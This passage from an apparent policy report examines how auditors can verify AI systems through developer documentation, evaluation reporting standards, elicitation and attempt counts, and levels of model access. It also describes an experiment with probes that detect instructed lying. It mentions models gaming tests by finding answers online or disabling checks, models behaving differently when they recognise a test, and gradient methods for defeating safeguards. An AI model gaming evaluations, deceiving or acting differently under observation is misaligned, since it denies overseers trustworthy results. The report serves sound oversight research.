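| Type, provenance and processing of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained the data, its scope, checks for unsuitable or biased data | Yes | Yes | No |
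| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | In days | Range | No |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy for training, computation for a benchmark task | Yes | Yes | No |

Downstream providers receive their part of the information without asking. The AI Office must request what it needs, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The form has no column for the public, and the transparency chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information, although the AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content.

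The form has no column for auditors, so an outside auditor sees a completed copy only if someone who has one passes it on. But the auditor knows that a signatory has the document and can ask for it. Signatories must update the documentation for new versions and keep the old editions until ten years after the model went on the market. An auditor with access to these editions could work out which description applied on a given day.

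The authenticity field is weakest for models that customers use online. A developer that distributes its model as a file can supply a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. An auditor can recompute the hash and check that it matches. For an online service, the developer can give a web address instead. The address shows where customers send their requests but not which model processes them, and the developer can replace the model without changing the address.

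The form has no fields for the system prompt, tools, safeguards, routing or internal use. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires developers of the most capable models to document much of this. They must send the AI Office a "Model Report" that includes the system prompt, the versions on the market or in use, how their safeguards differ, and any use of the model to develop or oversee other models. They must also keep a detailed description of how, as far as they know, the model fits into larger systems, and provide it on request.

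A Model Report can still be incomplete. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests comparing the developer's account of how it wants the model to behave with its advertising, its safety framework and the tests it ran. If the developer advertises a skill that is missing from that account, an auditor has reason to ask about it.

### AI bills of materials and model cards

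A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, organisations can use the list to find which of their products contain that component. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published a version for AI with 50 voluntary elements. They cover the system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, its security and performance, and the bill of materials itself.

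This list describes the whole system better than the EU form does. It includes the components, the flow of data between them and to outside services, and security controls such as input and output filters. It has no element for the system prompt or training computation. The working group also considered an element for how autonomously a system can act, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules.

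| Item | EU form | EU Model Report | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and lineage | Yes | Versions | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training computation | Yes | No | No |
| Data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Tools | No | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Routing | No | No explicit item | Partly, under data flow |
| Internal use | No | Yes | No |

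Companies may resist filing such lists. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department first proposed that makers of internet-connected vehicles submit a bill of materials every year. After commenters said the information was sensitive, the department instead required manufacturers to certify that they had checked their suppliers and to keep supporting documents, which it could request. These documents can be a bill of materials but don't have to be. The loss of a common format would probably matter more to auditors than the loss of the annual filing, because manufacturers can now keep quite different records.

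Model cards are older and less standardised. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model, describing its intended uses, its limitations and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a model that detected smiles in photographs, took up a page or two.

Developers of general-purpose models still use the term "model card" but decide for themselves what to include. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that model cards and technical reports generally omit essential information about the model itself. An auditor can therefore check the claims in a card but can't assume that two cards cover the same topics.

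### What developers publish

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computation; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they compiled the information themselves with help from an AI agent. Companies could then respond to their initial scores, and these responses raised the average by almost ten points.

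The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), average scores were low for disclosing several of the facts an auditor would use to identify a system. The 13 companies earned on average 15% of the points for properties of the training data, 26% for computation and 38% for basic information about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned nothing for basic model information. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computation for their final training run. All 13 companies published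 a change log, but six had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer might read that something had changed without being able to tell which version they were using.

The index measures only what companies publish, and a developer may show an auditor much more. Two members of the index's team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4%. They had the same documents and written criteria, and were deciding only whether a company had disclosed something. Auditors who have to decide whether a system is safe enough will probably disagree more often than they did.

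### Different ways of counting

Developers can interpret the same disclosure field differently. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went to data processing. Trial runs to choose the training settings, the final pre-training run (the main stage of training) and the later stages cost about $2 million each. If computation was roughly proportional to cost, a developer that counted only the final pre-training run would report a third as much computation as one that also counted the trial runs and later stages.

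Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its pre-training used 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 · N · D = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If pre-training took 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, and trial runs and later stages each took as many again, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵. The EU form requires developers to explain their method but lets them choose it until the Commission adopts a common one. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude, so they might see 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ for the same model, depending on which stages the developer counted. This problem would mostly be solved if developers reported trial runs, pre-training and later stages on separate lines, because auditors could then add up the same lines for each developer.

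Data is harder to standardise. Developers can choose the unit they report on the form, such as tokens, documents, images or hours of video, and hours of video can't be sensibly converted into documents. Even token counts can differ for the same text, because developers split text differently. Companies are asked to disclose their five largest sources of each kind of data for the index, and Wan and colleagues were lenient about how these were ranked.

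### When an audit conclusion goes out of date

Under the Safety and Security chapter, versions with different tools or safeguards can count as the same model, so a product's configuration can change after an audit while its name stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

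Take a chatbot with a filter that blocks some harmful requests before they reach the model. If the filter blocks a share *b* of them, and the model helps with a share *m* of the rest, the product's overall rate of harmful help is:

rate = (1 − b) × m

On 1 March an auditor finds that a chatbot's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and the model helps with 20% of those that get through, so the chatbot helps with 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of harmful requests. The limit is 5%, so it passes. Later that month, two teams respond to customer complaints about needless refusals. One rewrites the system prompt, and the model now helps with 40% of the harmful requests that get through. The other loosens the filter, which now blocks only 80%. Each team tests its own change against the March configuration and finds a rate of 4%, which is within the limit. But customers get both changes together, which raises the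 rate to 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, above the limit.

The chatbot now fails, although its name and model version have not changed. Every answer on the EU form could still be correct, because the form covers neither the prompt nor the filter. An AI bill of materials might have a new date but could still accurately list an input filter.

The Safety and Security chapter also requires developers to say in advance what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case that the risks are acceptable. They must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that case, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must do so before the change reaches the market. But the developer decides whether a change is material, and both teams in the example could honestly conclude that it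 is not.

A stricter rule for audits might be:

1. The audit report specifies the configuration that the auditor examined, and the developer logs every later change to it.
2. New model weights (the model's parameters), a new tool, the removal of a safeguard or a new setting for use, including use inside the company, is always a material change. The conclusion lapses until an auditor has reviewed the new configuration. A serious incident or a new way around the safeguards has the same effect.
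3. Before any other change goes live, the developer repeats the audit's tests on the new configuration, including all changes since the audit. The change is material if the results no longer support the conclusion with the original level of confidence.
4. Every conclusion lapses after six months.

If the developer had removed the filter, the conclusion would have lapsed under the second clause without any test. The third clause covers the two smaller changes. Suppose the audit used 1,000 harmful requests and the one-sided 95% limit from the receivables example. The original 20 harmful answers give an upper limit of about 2.9%, which is below 5%. After the prompt change, a repeat test might produce 40 harmful answers, or 4%. The upper limit would then be about 5.2%, so the conclusion would lapse. The developer could restore it with a larger test, because 160 harmful answers to 4,000 requests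 would lower the upper limit to about 4.6%. When the second team then loosened the filter, it would have to test both changes together, and a result of about 80 in 1,000 would fail.

The rule would create a lot of work if developers had to repeat every test by hand after correcting a typo in the system prompt, but they could automate many of the tests and combine minor edits into one release. A harder problem is that a developer that knows the 1,000 requests can adjust its filter to block exactly those. The auditor would therefore have to keep a private pool of requests and draw new ones each time. And repeating the tests reveals only changes in what they measure. If a new prompt left the rate of harmful help at 2% but made the chatbot more willing to flatter users or encourage their delusions, the developer would not detect this unless the original audit had tested for it too.

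## Disclosures about tests and their results

To repeat a developer's test, an auditor has to know how the developer ran it, and a published score rarely contains enough information. A score of 20% on a hacking test could come from a weak model, a strong model that the developer prompted badly, or a strong model whose best results the developer left out.

Three documents set out what a fuller account should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out and with what access. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026) advises outside testers on how to run and record automated tests. The Network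 consists of government bodies from nine countries and the EU.

### What an auditor needs to repeat a test

An auditor first needs to know what claim a test supports. A score of 55% on questions about laboratory work means little until the developer explains what it would show. Under STREAM, developers describe who might misuse the model, how they might do it, and which of the model's abilities they would use. For full marks, developers also state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against that risk, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing a score of 55% could set it at 60% and call the result reassuring.

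The auditor also needs the tasks, or at least their number, their format and a typical example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The report contained no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

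Even the answer format can change the conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version where the model picks the one correct answer from several options. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier version no longer distinguished between strong models.

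The system configuration matters for the same reason. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how often models answered safely on TruthfulQA, a test of whether they repeat common falsehoods. When software split up the work for the model and then combined the results, the rate of safe answers fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor who knows only the score without this software therefore can't apply a standard correction. A model with safeguards can also score higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this happened with o1 on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also makes a model somewhat less capable.

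Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If a developer spends an afternoon on prompts and reports a score of 20%, an attacker who spends a month might reach 60%. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which a single technique, such as giving the model tools or having it reason step by step, raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. An auditor therefore needs to know the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and the limits on time and output length. A statement such as "We used custom fine-tuning" doesn't give the auditor enough detail to judge whether the developer tried hard.

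Grading errors can also move a score across a threshold. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but the grader marks a quarter of those answers wrong because they use unexpected units, the reported score is 45%. Developers often use another AI model as the grader, and such graders can give inflated marks to answers from their own model family. The Network tells testers to compare an AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

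A human baseline shows what a score means in practice. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so an auditor also needs to know how the humans' test differed.

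Finally, an auditor needs the raw logs, which record what the model received, what it did and how the grader marked it. Logs can show reward hacking, as in METR's test of GPT-5.4. For example, a model might find the answers online or disable a check that its work is failing. Logs can also show that a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, in which case it might behave differently with real users. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

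### One model, several scores

Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks and has a probability of 0.2 of solving each one on any attempt, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 20%. Now suppose the developer allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The expected score is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

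If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, the model is far below the threshold when it gets one attempt per task and far above it when it gets ten and only one has to succeed. The score passes 50% between three attempts (49%) and four (59%). A developer could also count a task as solved only if most of the ten attempts succeed, which would give a score of about 0.6%.

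All of these scores are correct, but which one is most relevant depends on the danger. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so the 89% is relevant. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that they were wrong, so the 20% is probably closer to the real risk. An auditor who doesn't know how many attempts the developer allowed can't tell what the score measures.

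The score also needs a measure of uncertainty. For *n* tasks and a success rate *p*, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

The lower score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. The 89% score has a standard error of about 3 points. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between the two scores, but it can explain many smaller gaps that developers advertise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may therefore not be better.

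The example so far assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 80. Its score is then 20% whether it gets one attempt or ten. In general, a 20% score on one attempt is compatible with anything from 20% to 89% on ten, so an auditor can't convert one score into the other without the result of every attempt at every task.

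Repeating the test on this second model would give exactly 20% each time, but its score on 100 new tasks of the same kind would vary, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. According to ExecutiveGov, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, treats accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions as separate measures that need different calculations. A developer that publishes a margin of error should therefore state which measure the margin applies to.

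Failed runs and missing results can matter just as much. Suppose the test software crashes on 20 of 100 tasks and a model solves 40 of the remaining 80. The score is 40% if the developer counts the crashes as failures and 50% if it excludes them. If the developer runs the whole test on the first model five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 15%, even though each run was done properly. When the test measures something customers want, the developer may be tempted to report the highest score instead.

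One protection is preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plans before they get the model. An auditor can then compare the plan with the report and ask about anything missing. The Network considers this best practice.

### How the three standards compare

| Information | STREAM | Audit Cards | Network's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Threat, ability and scores that count as evidence | Purpose, scope and assumptions | Purpose and ability, defined before the test |
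| Tasks | Number, format and an example | Left to guidance on each type of test | Content, difficulty and format |
| Configuration | Model version and active safeguards | Scope, and access with or without safeguards | Version, provider, settings and safeguards |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, training and resource limits | General account of the set-up | Every setting tried, with reasons |
| Attempts | Number of runs and method of choosing answers | Left to guidance on each type of test | Number per task and how they combine |
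| Grading | Graders, process and agreement between them | How to interpret the scores | Same criteria for all models, human check on AI graders |
| Human baseline | Participants, scores and differences from the AI test | Left to guidance on each type of test | Where it suits the purpose |
| Raw logs | No | No | Full logs of tasks and AI grading |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar | Limitations in general | Standard error, interval or similar |
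| Failed runs and omitted results | Results under other conditions, or a statement that there were none | No explicit item | Discarded settings, faults and fixes |
| Auditor's access, time and payment | No | Yes | No |
| When the result becomes obsolete | No | Yes | No |

STREAM has the most precise requirements for a written report. Most criteria have a minimum for half a point and a fuller version for a whole point, and five people scored two reports with a draft of STREAM to check that their scores were consistent. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for the work. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if readers can see how bad the design was.

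The Network's document is more useful for checking a score afterwards, because it is the only one of the three that covers raw logs. But it only tells testers to keep the logs, so a disclosure law would also have to specify who may read them. Audit Cards add facts about the auditor that the other two mostly omit. A reader who learns that an auditor had three days and no access to a version without safeguards will rightly place less weight on a finding that the model seemed harmless.

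None of the three requires a developer to list every test it ran. STREAM applies to each evaluation in a report, so a developer could describe four reassuring tests perfectly, leave out an alarming fifth and still score well. Financial auditors also face the problem of incomplete disclosure.

### What reviewers found in published reports

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, choosing them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared across the reports, eight were fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

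A company could report one test much better than another. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so these scores show how much practice varied without a standard, not whether developers would follow one.

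Staufer and colleagues gave 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 between 0 and 2 points for each part of their template. The average was 0.86. Reports scored higher on what the testers examined (1.25) and how (1.15) than on the testers' access and resources (0.35) or on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). None stated when its findings would become obsolete. The seven reports from outside testers averaged 0.98, only slightly more than the developers' own (0.80), so a disclosure rule that covered only developers would leave many of these omissions in place.

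In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, test and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% of the groups. For tests of AI agents, every group lacked the agent's plan and limits. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same test, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

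Such gaps would matter less if outsiders regularly checked the scores, but for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from different organisations on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Two runs of the 100-task hacking test would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Without the settings and the number of tasks, an auditor can't tell which differences are real.

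### The trouble with fixed tests

Requiring every developer to run the same test in the same way would make much of this information unnecessary, but a single method can be unfair even when everyone follows it. Suppose model A scores 30% and model B 50% with a standard prompt, while prompts tailored to each model raise A to 60% and B to 55%. An auditor who saw only the standard-prompt scores would wrongly conclude that B is the more dangerous model.

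The Network deals with this by separating how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always mark every model's answers the same way. They should also use the same prompts and settings if they want to compare models under identical conditions, but not if they want to find out the most each model can do.

Fixed tests also go out of date. Once most models score close to the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and a test written for chatbots may miss what an agent does with a bank account. The Network's document excludes most of the newer and harder kinds of testing: testing agents, trying to break safeguards, observing how models tend to behave when they have a choice, and measuring uplift (how much a model helps a person do something, compared with a tool such as internet search). STREAM also leaves out uplift studies and attempts to break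 safeguards. The Network plans guidance on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and NIST is taking comments on a draft about uplift until February 2027. A law that required detailed compliance with today's documents would therefore cover some of the best-understood tests but omit several of the most important.

Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model that has seen them may score well without having the ability being tested. One check is to compare results on public and private questions. If a model scores 83% on 100 public questions and 60% on 100 equally hard private ones, the 23-point gap is nearly four times its standard error of about 6, so leakage is a likely explanation. ISED recommends holding back a large share of each test, because developers can use published questions to generate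 similar ones for training. Auditors need the questions to repeat a test, but each time they share them, a leak becomes more likely.

Testers can cause a milder form of the same problem themselves. If they adjust their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions, the score they report on those questions will be too high. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score. On a small test, avoiding an inflated score this way makes the result less precise. A test of 100 tasks might have only 25 left for the final score, which would double the standard error on a 20% score to 8 points.

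Developers may also tune their products to a test they know in advance. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A further concern with AI is that a model might detect a test and behave differently without anyone having programmed it to.

### Fixed records and open methods

A more promising rule would require every developer to disclose the items in the table above for each test, in the same format and with the result of each attempt. Testers could still choose whatever tasks, prompts and tools suited the model and the danger.

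In the hacking example, a record of ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks would let any auditor calculate the score based on one attempt, on any success in ten, or on a majority of the ten. Two auditors could still disagree about which score mattered, but the developer could not cause the disagreement by showing them different scores. With the logs, auditors could also mark the answers again years later with a better grader, even if the developer had withdrawn the model.

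Some of the necessary tools exist. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) provides a common format and a shared collection for test results. Evaluation Cards, which draw on *Every Eval Ever*, link each score to the exact test, part of the test and scoring rule behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" actually refers to the advanced questions in a 500-question version. But developers don't have to fill in every field, and the cards show what is missing without penalising it. A mandatory version would need a core set of required fields, or developers would probably continue to omit the settings they omit now.

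Some of the record could not be made public. ISED distinguishes between what testers can tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what only the developer should receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* similarly proposes three tiers for reporting biological tests. In most cases, an auditor would need the full record, even if the public version left out the test questions and the methods of getting past safeguards.

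Even a complete record can't supply results that nobody produced. If one developer allowed a single attempt and another allowed ten, an auditor can compare their first attempts but can't calculate the first developer's score for ten. If one tested its model with internet access and the other without, an auditor may learn from the records only that the results aren't comparable. That is better than making a false comparison, but it doesn't give customers and regulators the consistency they want.

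Repeating a test also doesn't guarantee the same answers. The Network notes that a model's output can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing. Providers may also serve a compressed version of a model that performs worse. An auditor should therefore expect a score within a stated margin of the original, rather than identical answers.

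Staufer and colleagues worry that more thorough reporting would take time away from testing, especially at small organisations. Software could save most of the settings and logs automatically, but people would still have to explain why they chose a test and what they think it shows. Auditors would also have to check the records against other evidence.

A small common test could restore some comparability while leaving developers free to choose their other tests. Every developer might run the same 100 private tasks, with ten attempts at each and the same limits on time and tools. An independent body would hold the tasks and regularly replace some of them, testing a few older models on both the old and new sets to measure whether the new tasks were harder. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started something similar with its AI Technology Evaluation,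 which grades models on data reserved for that evaluation. With 100 tasks, such a test could reliably separate a model that scores 20% from one that scores 50%, but not from one that scores 25%.

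## Access to models and confidential information

Test records let an auditor check the tests a developer chose to run. An auditor who wants to run different tests needs access to the model, which can range from a chat window to the numbers inside the network. Deeper access can expose trade secrets, so developers and auditors often disagree about how much is enough.

### What each kind of access can show

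A language model writes one token at a time. The layers of its network turn the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations. The model uses the last of these to calculate a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually with some randomness. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. An auditor might see only the finished reply, the reply and the probabilities, or every step of the calculation, including the activations.

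With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) also counts some extras as black-box access, such as the model's raw written reasoning, the ability to switch off filters, and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. The raw reasoning can help show whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it decided not to. The helpful-only version lets an auditor estimate what the model would do for someone who got past its refusals.

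Replies alone are a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to a certain dangerous request. If an auditor sends the request 1,000 times, the chance of seeing the model agree at least once is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If ten auditors ran this test, probably only about one would find the problem, although a million such requests from customers would produce about 100 harmful answers. If the first word of the reply shows whether the model will comply, an auditor who can see the output probabilities could read the figure of 0.0001 from a single request, and all ten auditors would get the same number.

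Charnock and colleagues class output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the auditor's own examples, and it can bring back abilities that earlier training taught the model not to show. It therefore gives a better estimate of the most that someone who stole the model, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get from it.

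White-box access also gives auditors all of a model's activations and its gradients, which show how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to break a safeguard instead of guessing. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

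| Audit question | Access that helps most |
|---|---|
| How often does the product help with harmful requests? | The product as customers use it |
| What could someone do after getting past the safeguards? | A helpful-only version with the filters off |
| How likely is a rare answer? | Output probabilities |
| Could more training bring out a hidden ability? | Fine-tuning |
| Is the model lying or holding back? | Raw reasoning and activations |
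| Which inputs defeat a filter? | The filter's scores, or the filter itself |

Deep access doesn't make the shallower kinds unnecessary, because the system prompt and filters around a model also affect how the product treats customers.

### Access Levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

Developers that sign the EU code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code allows three standards for what is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels that they believe match these standards. Each level includes everything in the one before.

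| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Replies, raw reasoning, versions from during training, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter scores | All activations and gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | Detailed settings, tool configurations, methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
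| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Possible use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Even AL1 requires more than some evaluators have received. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can give evaluators more time by starting earlier. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, though a model tested early may still change before release.

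The match with the EU code is an interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. They worked from public information about what developers already do. AL2 includes no more detail about training data than AL1 because no developer appears to have given more. If regulators defined the state of the art this way, developers could keep an item from being required by never providing it.

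The labels have also begun to change meaning. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but puts raw reasoning and the system prompt in AL2, whereas the original puts both in AL1. Two auditors with "AL1 access" to the same model could therefore differ in whether they can see its raw reasoning. It would be better for a law to list the items auditors can access than to name a level.

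Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. Where relevant, evaluators should also get the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. The forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when the model's users have it.

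Tying access to the audit question makes sense, because an auditor checking for biased answers needs different access from one checking for hidden abilities. But "sufficient" access is about as vague as "appropriate" access. A developer and an auditor could both accept AEF-1 and still argue for weeks about whether a study of deception requires access to the model's activations.

### Can more data make up for less access?

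Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access different audits need. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that looks at information from the audited model and estimates something about it. They varied three resources:

- Access: how far into the model the probe could see, from the final answer through raw scores to the hidden layers, which hold the activations.
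- Data: how many queries and answers the probe received.
- Computing power: the number of parameters in the probe.

They trained each probe on cases where they knew the truth, tested it on others, and ran every combination of resources 64 times. Write P(ℓ, n, p) for the best result with access ℓ, n queries and a probe of p parameters. If

P(low ℓ, high n, p) = P(high ℓ, low n, p)

then extra queries can replace the missing access. If no number of queries makes the two sides equal, they can't.

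The first task was to measure unfairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that make a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which marks group membership. The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the averages were 0.60 and 0.45, the gap would be 0.15.

Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access is expected, because the gap is a difference between outputs, which an auditor can already see.

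In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 classifiers. To make the fraud hard to spot, they chose a very similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

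A probe given only the yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. More queries improved scores up to around 100 per model, but only for probes given more than the decisions.

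The third task used four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Users had asked each model whether statements were true, and a hidden instruction told it either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its average scores show that access and data partly replaced each other:

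| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as much data helped almost as much as access to one hidden layer. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. So a developer that refused to give access to its whole model could still give an auditor most of the benefit for detecting lies by sharing the activations of one layer.

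These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 transcripts, extra data tended to make probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the old kind.

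### What this means for a single access rule

Charnock and colleagues think that different aspects of access generally can't replace one another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside the model, however many documents the auditor has. Goyal and colleagues found that whether one aspect can replace another depends on the task. No number of queries exposed the swapped answers without some access to the model's internals, but queries mattered most for measuring unfairness.

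A law would do better to set a minimum package of access, data and computing power for each audit question, and give the same package to every auditor who asks that question, than to give all auditors the same access whatever they are auditing. Some kinds of cheating would be undetectable if auditors could see only the model's answers. Giving every auditor all the activations would expose trade secrets in fairness audits, which hardly benefit from seeing them.

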